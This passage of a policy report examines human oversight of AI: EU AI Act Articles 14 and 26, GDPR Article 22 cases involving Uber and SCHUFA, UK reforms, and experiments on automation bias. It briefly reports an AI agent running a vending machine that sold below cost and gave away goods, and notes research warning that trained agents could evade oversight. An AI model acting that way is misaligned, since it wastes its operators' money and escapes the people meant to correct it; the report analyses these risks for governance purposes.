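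The overseer must be free, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system. She needs both permission and enough time to act before the output takes effect. If the software emails rejections as soon as it ranks applicants, she can correct the record later, but a rejected applicant may already have accepted another job.

Finally, she must be able to intervene or to halt the system "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. This is simple for a ranking tool, because the applications can go back into a queue. It is harder if the software is partway through sending 3,000 rejections, booking interviews and changing the staff database. Someone has to work out beforehand where it could safely stop.

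Article 14 requires the provider to make all this possible, but a system could meet that standard even if the overseer misses a serious error.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a check for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. If cameras at a football ground identify a man as a banned supporter, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the identification before the club acts on it. Under Article 12, the system's logs must also identify these people. This is one of the few places where the Act requires a record of individual names.

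How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 10 per cent of them. One checker would let 100 through, and two whose errors were independent would let through about 10. But if half of each checker's errors involved faces so alike that they would fool anyone, two checkers would let through about 53. Showing both checkers the software's confidence score would probably make their errors more alike.

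EU and national lawmakers can waive the requirement for a second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so some of the people with the most to lose may have their match checked by only one person.

### The provider builds and the deployer staffs

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, which must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

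The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law.

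Support is the requirement employers are most likely to neglect. The insurance employee with 72 seconds for each decision might have good training and full authority to say no, but still be unable to do the job. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff.

Oversight can fail even if the provider and the supermarket have each done something sensible. Suppose the provider's instructions require the supermarket to review every application before rejecting it. The supermarket receives 9,000 applications a week and assigns two recruiters, who would have about 30 seconds for each even if they did nothing else. The provider can say it specified a proper review, and the supermarket can say it assigned trained people with authority. A regulator would have a better case against the supermarket, because it knew how many applications it received. But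 the provider also had to identify measures that were appropriate for a deployer to carry out.

If the supermarket turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, it may become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet Article 14 itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act to require the original provider to help in such cases by disclosing known limitations and ways in which the system fails. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. The recruiter could then be overseeing the tool without being told about weaknesses that the original provider knows about.

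The same amendments weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their employees' AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained.

### Fines for the organisation, uncertainty for the overseer

"Operators", a term that covers providers and deployers, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for breaches, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 99 Penalties Fines Deployer Guide* states that these fines apply to breaches of the deployer's duties under Article 26. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for smaller ones, which are the majority.

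An employee who oversees a system is not an operator. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body that uses a system "under its authority", and the recruiter uses the system under her employer's authority. A self-employed recruiter who bought the same software would be both deployer and overseer, and could face a fine herself.

The Act therefore meets only half the requirements for standing, because it gives the employed overseer authority over the system but does not expose her to sanctions. It also has no equivalent of the British senior manager above her, so nobody inside the supermarket has to answer personally to the regulator for how the software treats applicants. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness, gives accountability as one reason for assigning oversight to people, since an AI system cannot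 be legally liable. It concludes that the Act only partly puts such aims into practice.

The Act does not protect the human overseer from being held personally accountable. Her employer can discipline her, a professional body can strike her off if she is a doctor or lawyer, and an injured person may be able to sue her under national law. Each country's courts decide whether an overseer who missed an error was negligent. Data protection law separately restricts some automated decisions, but those duties also fall mainly on organisations.

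The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with problems of evidence in civil claims over AI. It withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025 and has announced no successor, according to Bauer. The Product Liability Directive remains, but it eases those problems only in claims over defective products. It covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it does not help an applicant who has lost only the chance of a job.

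If software misreads a scan, a doctor accepts the reading and a patient's cancer goes undetected, the patient can bring a claim against the software's manufacturer under the directive. If he sues the hospital for careless oversight, he will generally have to prove fault under national law. The doctor's fault may be the easiest to prove, because the log may show that she clicked "confirm" after nine seconds but is unlikely to show that managers had decided to double her caseload.

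Critics call a person in this position a "liability sponge", an idea close to Elish's moral crumple zone, because she takes on liability that belongs partly to those who designed, bought or staffed the system. In a chapter on Article 14, summarised by Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink analyses what would make oversight effective, looking at the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. She warns against assuming that having a human in the loop is enough to make decisions safer or fairer. The doctor with nine seconds has the authority, but her working environment prevents her from using it.

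Under Article 26, the doctor can argue in her defence that the hospital had a legal duty to support her and did not. This puts her in a stronger position than an employee whose firm appointed her to oversee a machine without being legally required to. There is a real danger that she will take the blame for the system's failures, but it comes more from national law and employers' habits than from the Act's own penalties.

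Verfassungsblog (2025) argues more broadly that Article 14 presumes overseers with almost superhuman capacities and could become an "empty shell". Few recruiters could do everything on the list well, but the Act refers to "natural persons" in the plural, so the supermarket could have an analyst watch for anomalies while the recruiter handles individual cases. Splitting the work would make it more realistic, but if neither noticed a pattern of bad rejections, each could reasonably say that she had expected the other to spot it.

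### Later dates and a missing standard

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Union has clarified that this exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell the first copy of its ranking software in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without building in anything Article 14 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

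Machinery now follows separate rules. The Commission must add requirements matching Article 14 to the EU's machinery law by August 2028, but it does not have to copy Article 26. A factory robot may therefore come with good controls for an overseer while its owner has no duty under the AI Act to provide a competent overseer.

The EU gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Without a standard to follow, a provider has to justify its own design. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the draft was still confidential and had not reached public consultation. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish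 in the last quarter of 2026.

Even a finished standard may not settle whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that assessors can check documentation or accuracy against thresholds and checklists, but that effective oversight is harder to test this way. For example, an assessor can find out in an afternoon whether a stop button works, but it is harder to find out whether the recruiter would still press it after eight months of sensible rankings. Bauer similarly notes that regulators can see that a company has assigned and trained someone, but not whether she can still catch a mistake.

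### Agents that act faster than anyone can watch

Oversight is harder with AI agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach suits systems whose limits and risks stay fairly stable after launch, but suits agents badly because they are meant to work largely without people. An overseer can read a ranked list of applicants and then decide whether to stop the system, but an agent may have acted on the list before anyone has read it.

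In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude chose the stock and set the prices. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and it had lost money by the end of the month. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

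An overseer with a stop button would probably have noticed the fish in time. The discounts are harder to spot because each one looks like ordinary shopkeeping, and the harm comes from how many there are. The overseer would have to add up the transactions to see it, after the money had already been lost.

A vending machine isn't a high-risk system, so the Act didn't require anyone to assign it an overseer. Many office agents aren't high-risk either. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, even an attentive overseer would not make such an agent compliant, and its provider would have to limit the drift or keep the agent out of high-risk work.

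### Setting the limits before the run

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that much of the human judgement should happen before the agent starts. They agree that approving every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and that reviewing only the overall pattern is too crude to prevent harm.

The paper's example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Before the agent starts, she writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the rules and constraints it must respect, the values it should serve and when it must hand a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the reasons the agent recorded, and revises the agenda for the next run.

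The idea draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise automation, which divides the work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. People are worst at prolonged monitoring, so Baum and colleagues put more emphasis on the stages before and after it. They also want the agenda to include commitments that a human secretary would pick up from colleagues. For example, an agent could reveal unpublished research in a prompt, polite reply to a journalist because nobody had told it that the group kept such work confidential.

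Limits on what an agent may do are likely to work better than lists of what it must avoid, because people can't foresee everything. Nobody running an office vending machine would think to forbid live fish, but a list of approved products would have ruled them out, and a minimum price for each item would have stopped the sales below cost.

If the agent itself decides whether an email is confidential and must be handed to a human, it will fail to escalate the ones it misjudges. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could produce agents that evade oversight. A separate program that triggers the handover by counting payments or outgoing emails would be safer, though it could not recognise a tactless reply.

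Baum and colleagues hold the person who sets an agent's agenda to "strict moral answerability", meaning that she owes an explanation for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This duty is moral and doesn't by itself expose her to a fine. They also separate failures in specifying the agenda, translating it for the agent, complying with it and inspecting the results, so that investigators know where to look. For example, the supermarket's head of recruitment is responsible if she never told an agent to refer applicants with disabilities to a person, but the provider has more to explain if she did and its software ignored the instruction.

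The proposal's main attraction for accountability is that it gives the important decisions to someone with the authority to make them. A head of recruitment can decide that no agent may reject an applicant without review, but the recruiter watching the screen usually can't. However, the case for the proposal is philosophical and isn't based on evidence that people write good agendas or read the logs afterwards.

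Baum and colleagues say their approach is arguably compatible with Article 14. Rules set in advance would probably not be enough on their own, because the article requires effective oversight while a system is in use and the ability to override and stop it. They present their approach as an addition to live intervention, so someone still has to be available when the agent hands over a problem.

### How large a contractual penalty can be

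Bauer approaches oversight through contracts. A client who buys AI-assisted expert work, such as a tax opinion, cannot tell from the document whether the provider still employs people who could have caught a serious mistake. A provider that does can more easily afford to promise a large payment if the work fails, so the promise could be evidence of real oversight, provided that a court would enforce it. The penalty in Bauer's model is this contractual payment, not a fine under Article 99.

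The payment has to exceed the client's loss because some failures are impossible to prove. If a client can prove 68 failures in every 100, a promise to repay a €100,000 loss is worth only €68,000 on average. To make up the difference, the provider would have to promise about €147,000. Proof becomes harder when the software that checks the work runs on the same underlying model as the software that produced it, since both may miss the same errors. The promise also can't usefully exceed what the provider and its insurers can pay.

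Courts also limit the payments a contract can require for a breach. Under a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, such a payment is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. That interest can go beyond compensation, and in one of the two cases it was the running of a car park. Bauer supposes that a court might also recognise an interest in keeping human experts able to step in when AI fails.

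He then makes three assumptions:

- Contracts always demand the largest multiple of the loss that the law could allow, which he sets at four for England. A court enforces it in full if it recognises the interest and otherwise awards only the loss.
- A court recognises the interest only if promises of that kind would really distinguish capable providers from the rest, given what the market expects courts to enforce.
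- Cases differ in how easily a client can prove a failure, so some need a larger multiple than others.

Let *m* be the multiple that the market expects courts to enforce, and *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which *m* is large enough for the promise to work. For England, the average multiple that courts actually enforce is then

*D*(*m*) = 1 + 3*F*(*m*).

Every client who proves a failure recovers the loss, and those in the share *F*(*m*) recover an additional three times the loss. If lawyers expect a multiple of 2, the promise works in about 46 per cent of cases and courts enforce 2.38 on average. Expectations then rise, so more promises work and the multiple climbs to 4. If lawyers expect 1.5, which is below the tipping point of 1.77, courts enforce only about 1.02 on average and expectations fall to 1.

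So the enforceable penalty could settle at either four times the loss or the loss alone, and two countries with identical laws and markets could settle at different levels because they started with different expectations. At the lower level, promises no longer show which providers have kept capable people. A shortage of insurance can push a market there. In one of Bauer's calculations, providers can temporarily pay only 1.5 times the loss. If insurance returns after one period, the penalty recovers to the higher level, but if it returns after three, the penalty does not recover. When he adds random shocks, recovery becomes possible but can take extremely long.

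Bauer checked the core of the argument with the proof checker Lean, so any doubts concern the assumptions. He knows of no court that has recognised an interest in preserving human capability, and he chose the numbers to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from contract data. The first assumption also matters a great deal. He shows that if each contract named only the multiple the market expected, and courts enforced just that, the tipping point would vanish and expectations would fall to 1 from anywhere within the range of cases.

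His second assumption seems the least realistic. A judge usually has two companies and one contract in front of her, and may uphold a clause because experienced businesses agreed to it, without considering whether similar clauses distinguish good providers from bad ones. The English figures also have limited relevance to the AI Act, which does not apply as domestic law in England. In Austria, where judges can reduce agreed penalties, Bauer finds that only the lower outcome is possible. (He runs a compliance consultancy, an interest that he discloses.)

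Companies may not need the courts to change the rule on penalties. Bauer accepts that they can avoid it by making the arrangement part of the main bargain, so the harm from a restrictive rule cannot exceed the cost of drafting such terms. For example, a client could agree to pay a monthly fee for two qualified reviewers named in the contract, and owe nothing for any month when they were unavailable.

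## The Uber drivers' case: a court examines the human reviewers

Courts could judge human reviewers before the AI Act, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since 2018 and limits the decisions that software can make alone. In 2023 a Dutch court used it to examine whether the people who checked Uber's fraud software had made any difference to the outcome.

### What a company gains from a human decision

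Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as the refusal of a loan usually would. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, and safeguards apply even to these. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives the example of an insurance customer whose contract depends on an automated decision. A phone line on which she can ask a human to reconsider would protect her interests.

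The prohibition applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to the same work, automated systems often supplement human judgement in practice and so appear to escape the prohibition. A company that can show that a person took the decision doesn't need an exception.

A company that involves a person in its decisions may also avoid having to explain its software. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal confined that right to decisions without real human involvement. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. The reading also gives companies a reason to hire someone simply to approve what the software decides.

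European data protection authorities had tried to prevent token human review. For human involvement to be meaningful, their guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

### Four drivers and a team in Kraków

Uber accused four drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. Three were in Britain and one was in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber's messages to three of them did not specify what they had done wrong. Uber told all four that the decision was final.

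Uber's software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Uber said that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision, and that internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's findings. The team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

In March 2021 the district court accepted that Uber's reviewers provided meaningful human involvement. The law firm De Clercq explains that the court relied on Uber's description of the process, in which a specialised team applied its own knowledge and experience and two reviewers had to agree before Uber closed an account.

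On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. It also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding what to do. It held that Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer.

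Uber could describe its reviewers as specialists, but their qualifications show only that they could have spotted a mistake, not that they looked for one in these three cases.

The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. He therefore had no right to an explanation of the software. But an interview is fairly weak evidence of that intervention, since the interviewer may have already made up her mind.

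The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's process but differed over how much proof they required. The Kraków team may have worked carefully, and Uber may have failed to prove it. A company that cannot prove its reviewers were careful loses even if they were, so it needs records of what they read, whom they spoke to and why they agreed with the software.

### The penalties

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors had counted in the decision and how much weight they carried. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court considered a complete refusal disproportionate.

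Six months later the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two of the drivers. Penalty payments of €4,000 a day had by then reached €584,000. The drivers wanted to know how the software had judged them. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, Uber had supplied only more information about its human reviewers.

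In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, over a separate complaint that began with drivers in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, the fine concerned temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

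Uber said it would appeal. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also argued that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers one year of a case that runs from 2018 to 2022 and leaves out the fraud suspensions.

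The fine shows that a company has to look at each step separately. An automatic suspension takes away a driver's income, and even an excellent reviewer who decides a week later whether to close the account permanently can't make up for that.

In a 2026 collective action, a foundation called WIE International argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, according to a document from Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website. Ride offers go out too quickly for a person to approve each one, so if the claim is right, Uber would need one of the article's exceptions. The foundation argues that none applies.

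All these sanctions fall on the company. The GDPR puts the duty on the organisation that controls the data, so neither the reviewers in Kraków nor the manager who set their protocols had to answer to the court personally.

### A reviewer who passes and one who fails

Taken together, the ruling and the European guidelines require a company to show that its reviewer had the competence and authority to change the result, personally examined the relevant facts and could have changed this particular decision. The fourth driver's case shows that contact with the person affected is strong evidence of such a review.

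Suppose a parcel company's software flags couriers who record deliveries far from the customer's address. Ines, who reviews the flags, opens one courier's delivery photographs and rings him. He explains that the building's post room is round the corner. She checks the map, keeps his account open and writes down why. Last quarter she rejected 31 of 240 flags. Her reviews would probably pass the court's test, including those where she agreed with the software.

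Her colleague Paul sees only a name and a fraud score. He can confirm the fraud or refer the case to his manager, who will ask why he is behind target. He has confirmed 1,900 flags in a row and keeps no notes. Paul would fail, and adding a second reviewer with the same screen wouldn't help. His record of agreement alone doesn't prove this, because the software might be very accurate, but he can't tell whether it is.

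Paul's employer is also at fault. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which introduces practical guidance from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome of a review. The guidance therefore covers the design of the technology, the process and its governance as well as the reviewer.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

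Ines and Paul work for the company whose software they check. In lending, the person who signs the refusal often works for a different organisation from the one that owns the software.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A woman refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. It gave her only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

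The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. The Dutch government explained in a letter (Eerste Kamer, 2025) that, under the ruling, producing an automated score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the outcome depends mainly on that score, even when a human makes the final decision. Otherwise the agency could say it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it had never seen how it was calculated.

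A loan officer's signature therefore doesn't protect the agency if she nearly always follows the score. The agency needs an exception under Article 22 for the score itself, and may have to explain it to the borrower. The borrower can then at least question someone who knows how the calculation works, which the American loan officers interviewed by Lee and colleagues often did not know.

It also makes the agency's legal position depend on how other companies use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses everyone with a score below 600, while another also reads payslips and lends to a third of the people below that score. The same score is presumably a decision at the first bank and only a piece of evidence at the second. The agency can ask both banks about their practices, but it can't observe their loan officers at work.

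Public bodies face a similar problem when software selects people for investigation. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that such selection is lawful without special legislation if the body has addressed the risk of discrimination beforehand and a person then makes a meaningful assessment. So software may flag a benefits claim for checking, but the investigator must be free to find nothing wrong with it.

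The reasoning in SCHUFA could extend to AI agents. If one company's agent rates a refund request as probable fraud, and a shop's agent closes the customer's account because of that rating, the rating itself may count as the decision. A shop employee's approval would not change that if the employee didn't know the reasons for the rating.

### Britain replaces the ban with safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Companies can now let software make most significant decisions alone if they inform the person, let her respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention.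 Strict limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, an employer must ensure that a human can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The Kraków team would have met that description on paper, so the test's effect will depend largely on how much evidence the British regulator demands.

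The regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling* on 31 March 2026. The consultation ran until 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version in the summer. According to Wiggin, another law firm, the draft defines "decision" broadly, which makes it harder for a company to argue that its software only makes recommendations. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

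The change gives companies less reason to pretend that a person decided. In the EU, a company that fails the test has broken the law unless an exception applies. In Britain, it can usually admit that the software decided and offer the safeguards. But a company with a meaningful reviewer doesn't have to offer those safeguards, so Paul's employer still has a reason to present him as a meaningful reviewer like Ines. A courier who has to ask for a human review after his account closes may also be out of work until the review is finished.

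### A gate and a switch

The AI Act approaches human involvement differently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate, because nothing happens without her, and an overseer on the loop to a switch, because the process runs by itself but she can change its course.

According to Baum and Laux, the test under the wording of Article 22 is whether a person took part in the decision, while under Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight, it is whether a person was able to correct the decision. No account closes until Paul clicks, but he doesn't oversee anything. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer who can step in may protect people better than someone who has to approve every case.

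This is a fair reading of the wording, but the Amsterdam court and the European guidelines already require more than the presence of a human reviewer. The two tests are closer in practice than they appear in the comparison, though a company can still pass one and fail the other.

Suppose the parcel company trains its staff well, and its software closes accounts at midnight unless a staff member objects. That might count as effective oversight under Article 14. But if nobody opens a courier's file before midnight, the software alone has closed his account, which Article 22 may forbid. Conversely, Ines could judge every case fairly and still miss a pattern across districts, as the supermarket's recruiter did.

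Giving both jobs to Ines would be cheaper, but Baum and Laux warn that a person whose actions keep a process running may lose the distance she needs to oversee it. They suggest that someone outside the process review the overall pattern of decisions. At the parcel company, that person could also find Paul's 1,900 confirmations.

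## Tests of whether accountable people catch AI errors

Regulators that require a named accountable person assume that someone who has to answer for an AI system will check what it does. Paul, the reviewer who confirmed 1,900 fraud flags in a row, might look harder at the next one if he knew he would have to defend it. Laboratory experiments offer some support for this idea, but the effect depends on what people expect to answer for. Lawyers who cite rulings that an AI system invented are a tougher test, because they already sign for their work and judges already punish them for such citations.

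### Students in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early evidence comes from a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered with a joystick, followed their position on a map and watched gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

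The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had to watch the gauges themselves missed only 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed this bad advice an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never followed it. The students thought the aid was less reliable than it really was, so blind faith in it doesn't explain this.

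The aid still improved the overall results, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 without it to about 89 with it. An employer who looked only at the totals would see the improvement but not how often the students missed the aid's mistakes.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a similar task to test whether accountability helps. They told students in different groups that they would later have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed or their steering. A comparison group did not expect to justify anything. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed bad advice less often. Accountability for speed or steering did not have these benefits.

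This is unsurprising, since a student who will have to explain slow responses has a reason not to stop and check the gauges. The insurance employee has a similar reason not to check the AI's work, because her firm holds her accountable for the number of cases she clears rather than for catching errors.

An interview with an experimenter also differs greatly from a regulator's investigation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, pointed out that in earlier experiments the researcher was present as an authority figure, and that nobody knew how long the effect lasted. He had 40 people play a computer simulation alongside an automated partner. He told half of them that an interview would follow and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, all concerning how they played, but those expecting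 an interview did not feel significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. Wilkins considered the results inconclusive. His comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because people who think nobody is recording their work have less reason than usual to try.

Accountability may matter most when an automated aid is less reliable. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

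Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. Perhaps an experimenter's instruction adds little for people who are already responsible for passengers' lives. Feeling accountable may not cause the checking, since conscientious pilots are probably more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. A regulator can require that someone be named as accountable, but can't be sure that person will feel accountable.

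Habit may lead people to miss more AI errors at work than in a laboratory. A researcher writing in Tech Policy Press reports that people came to rely more over time on AI systems that gave them direct answers, and that this made them worse at detecting even obvious errors later. An experiment that lasts an hour or two would miss most of this effect.

### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

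The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

To create applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, to represent doing a job. The same people received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much of the proceeds to send back, to represent repaying a bank. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models used neither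 and were less accurate, at about 85 per cent compared with 91 or 92.

Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The screen showed how the model had graded each characteristic, and the researchers warned the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if their chosen applicant solved more sums or repaid more money.

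Participants followed the generic models, which discriminated, as readily as the fair ones. Without the models, they tended to favour women over men. The fair models removed that preference, and the generic models reversed it. The generic models also made participants less likely to choose Italians, and the fair models did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Automation bias does not explain this result well, because the professionals did not follow the AI very closely. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attributed the professionals' behaviour to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The professionals often overruled the AI, but partly to suit their own preferences, so both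 its bias and theirs affected the outcome.

This makes it harder to use overrides as evidence of good review. Ines, the parcel company's careful reviewer, rejected 31 of 240 flags, which would probably impress a court, but a colleague who rejected 31 of them arbitrarily would have the same override rate. Judging a reviewer therefore requires looking at which flags they reject and why.

Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain their behaviour. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI, and complained that without feedback they could not tell whether they or the AI had been right. The Commission's summary, by the EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

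That conclusion is fair for the kind of oversight the researchers tested. Many of these people would meet the AI Act's requirement for competent overseers, and they had a clear warning. But they were accountable only for how well their applicants performed, with a reward of about five euros, and nobody would ask them why they had turned down eight women in a row. If the simulator results carry over, accountability for fairness might have changed their choices, but the experiment did not test that.

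### What a human adds to a good model

Legislators required human oversight long before they had much evidence that it worked. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's complaint that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thought the policies could do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and helps the agency that bought it avoid accountability. Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

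A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Their results fell furthest short in tasks that involved making decisions, but improved in tasks that involved creating something. The combination outperformed both the human and the AI when the human was the better of the two, but adding a human to a better AI made the results worse.

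Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this is true only in comparison with the AI alone. Suppose software judges 90 of 100 claims correctly, an employee judges 75 correctly, and together they judge 86 correctly. The company gets 11 more correct decisions than it did when the employee worked alone, but four fewer than it would if she couldn't overrule the software. It can justify losing those four only if she catches the errors that matter most, or if customers need somebody who can answer for the result. Average accuracy doesn't show whether either condition is met. The experiments also used models much weaker than those of 2026, so the human presumably starts out better than the AI in fewer cases now.

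The loan officers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed could not overrule the software. Wilkins cites a 1999 review of the psychology of accountability, which found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before they decided and didn't know who their audience would be. It comes too late for a loan officer, who meets the customer after the software has decided. She presumably also knows that her employer expects her to stand by the refusal, so she may put her effort into making it sound reasonable.

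### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

Unlike those loan officers, a lawyer who files a document in court can look up every ruling she cites and delete any she can't find. She is trained to do this, usually has days to do it, and knows that a judge may punish her if she doesn't.

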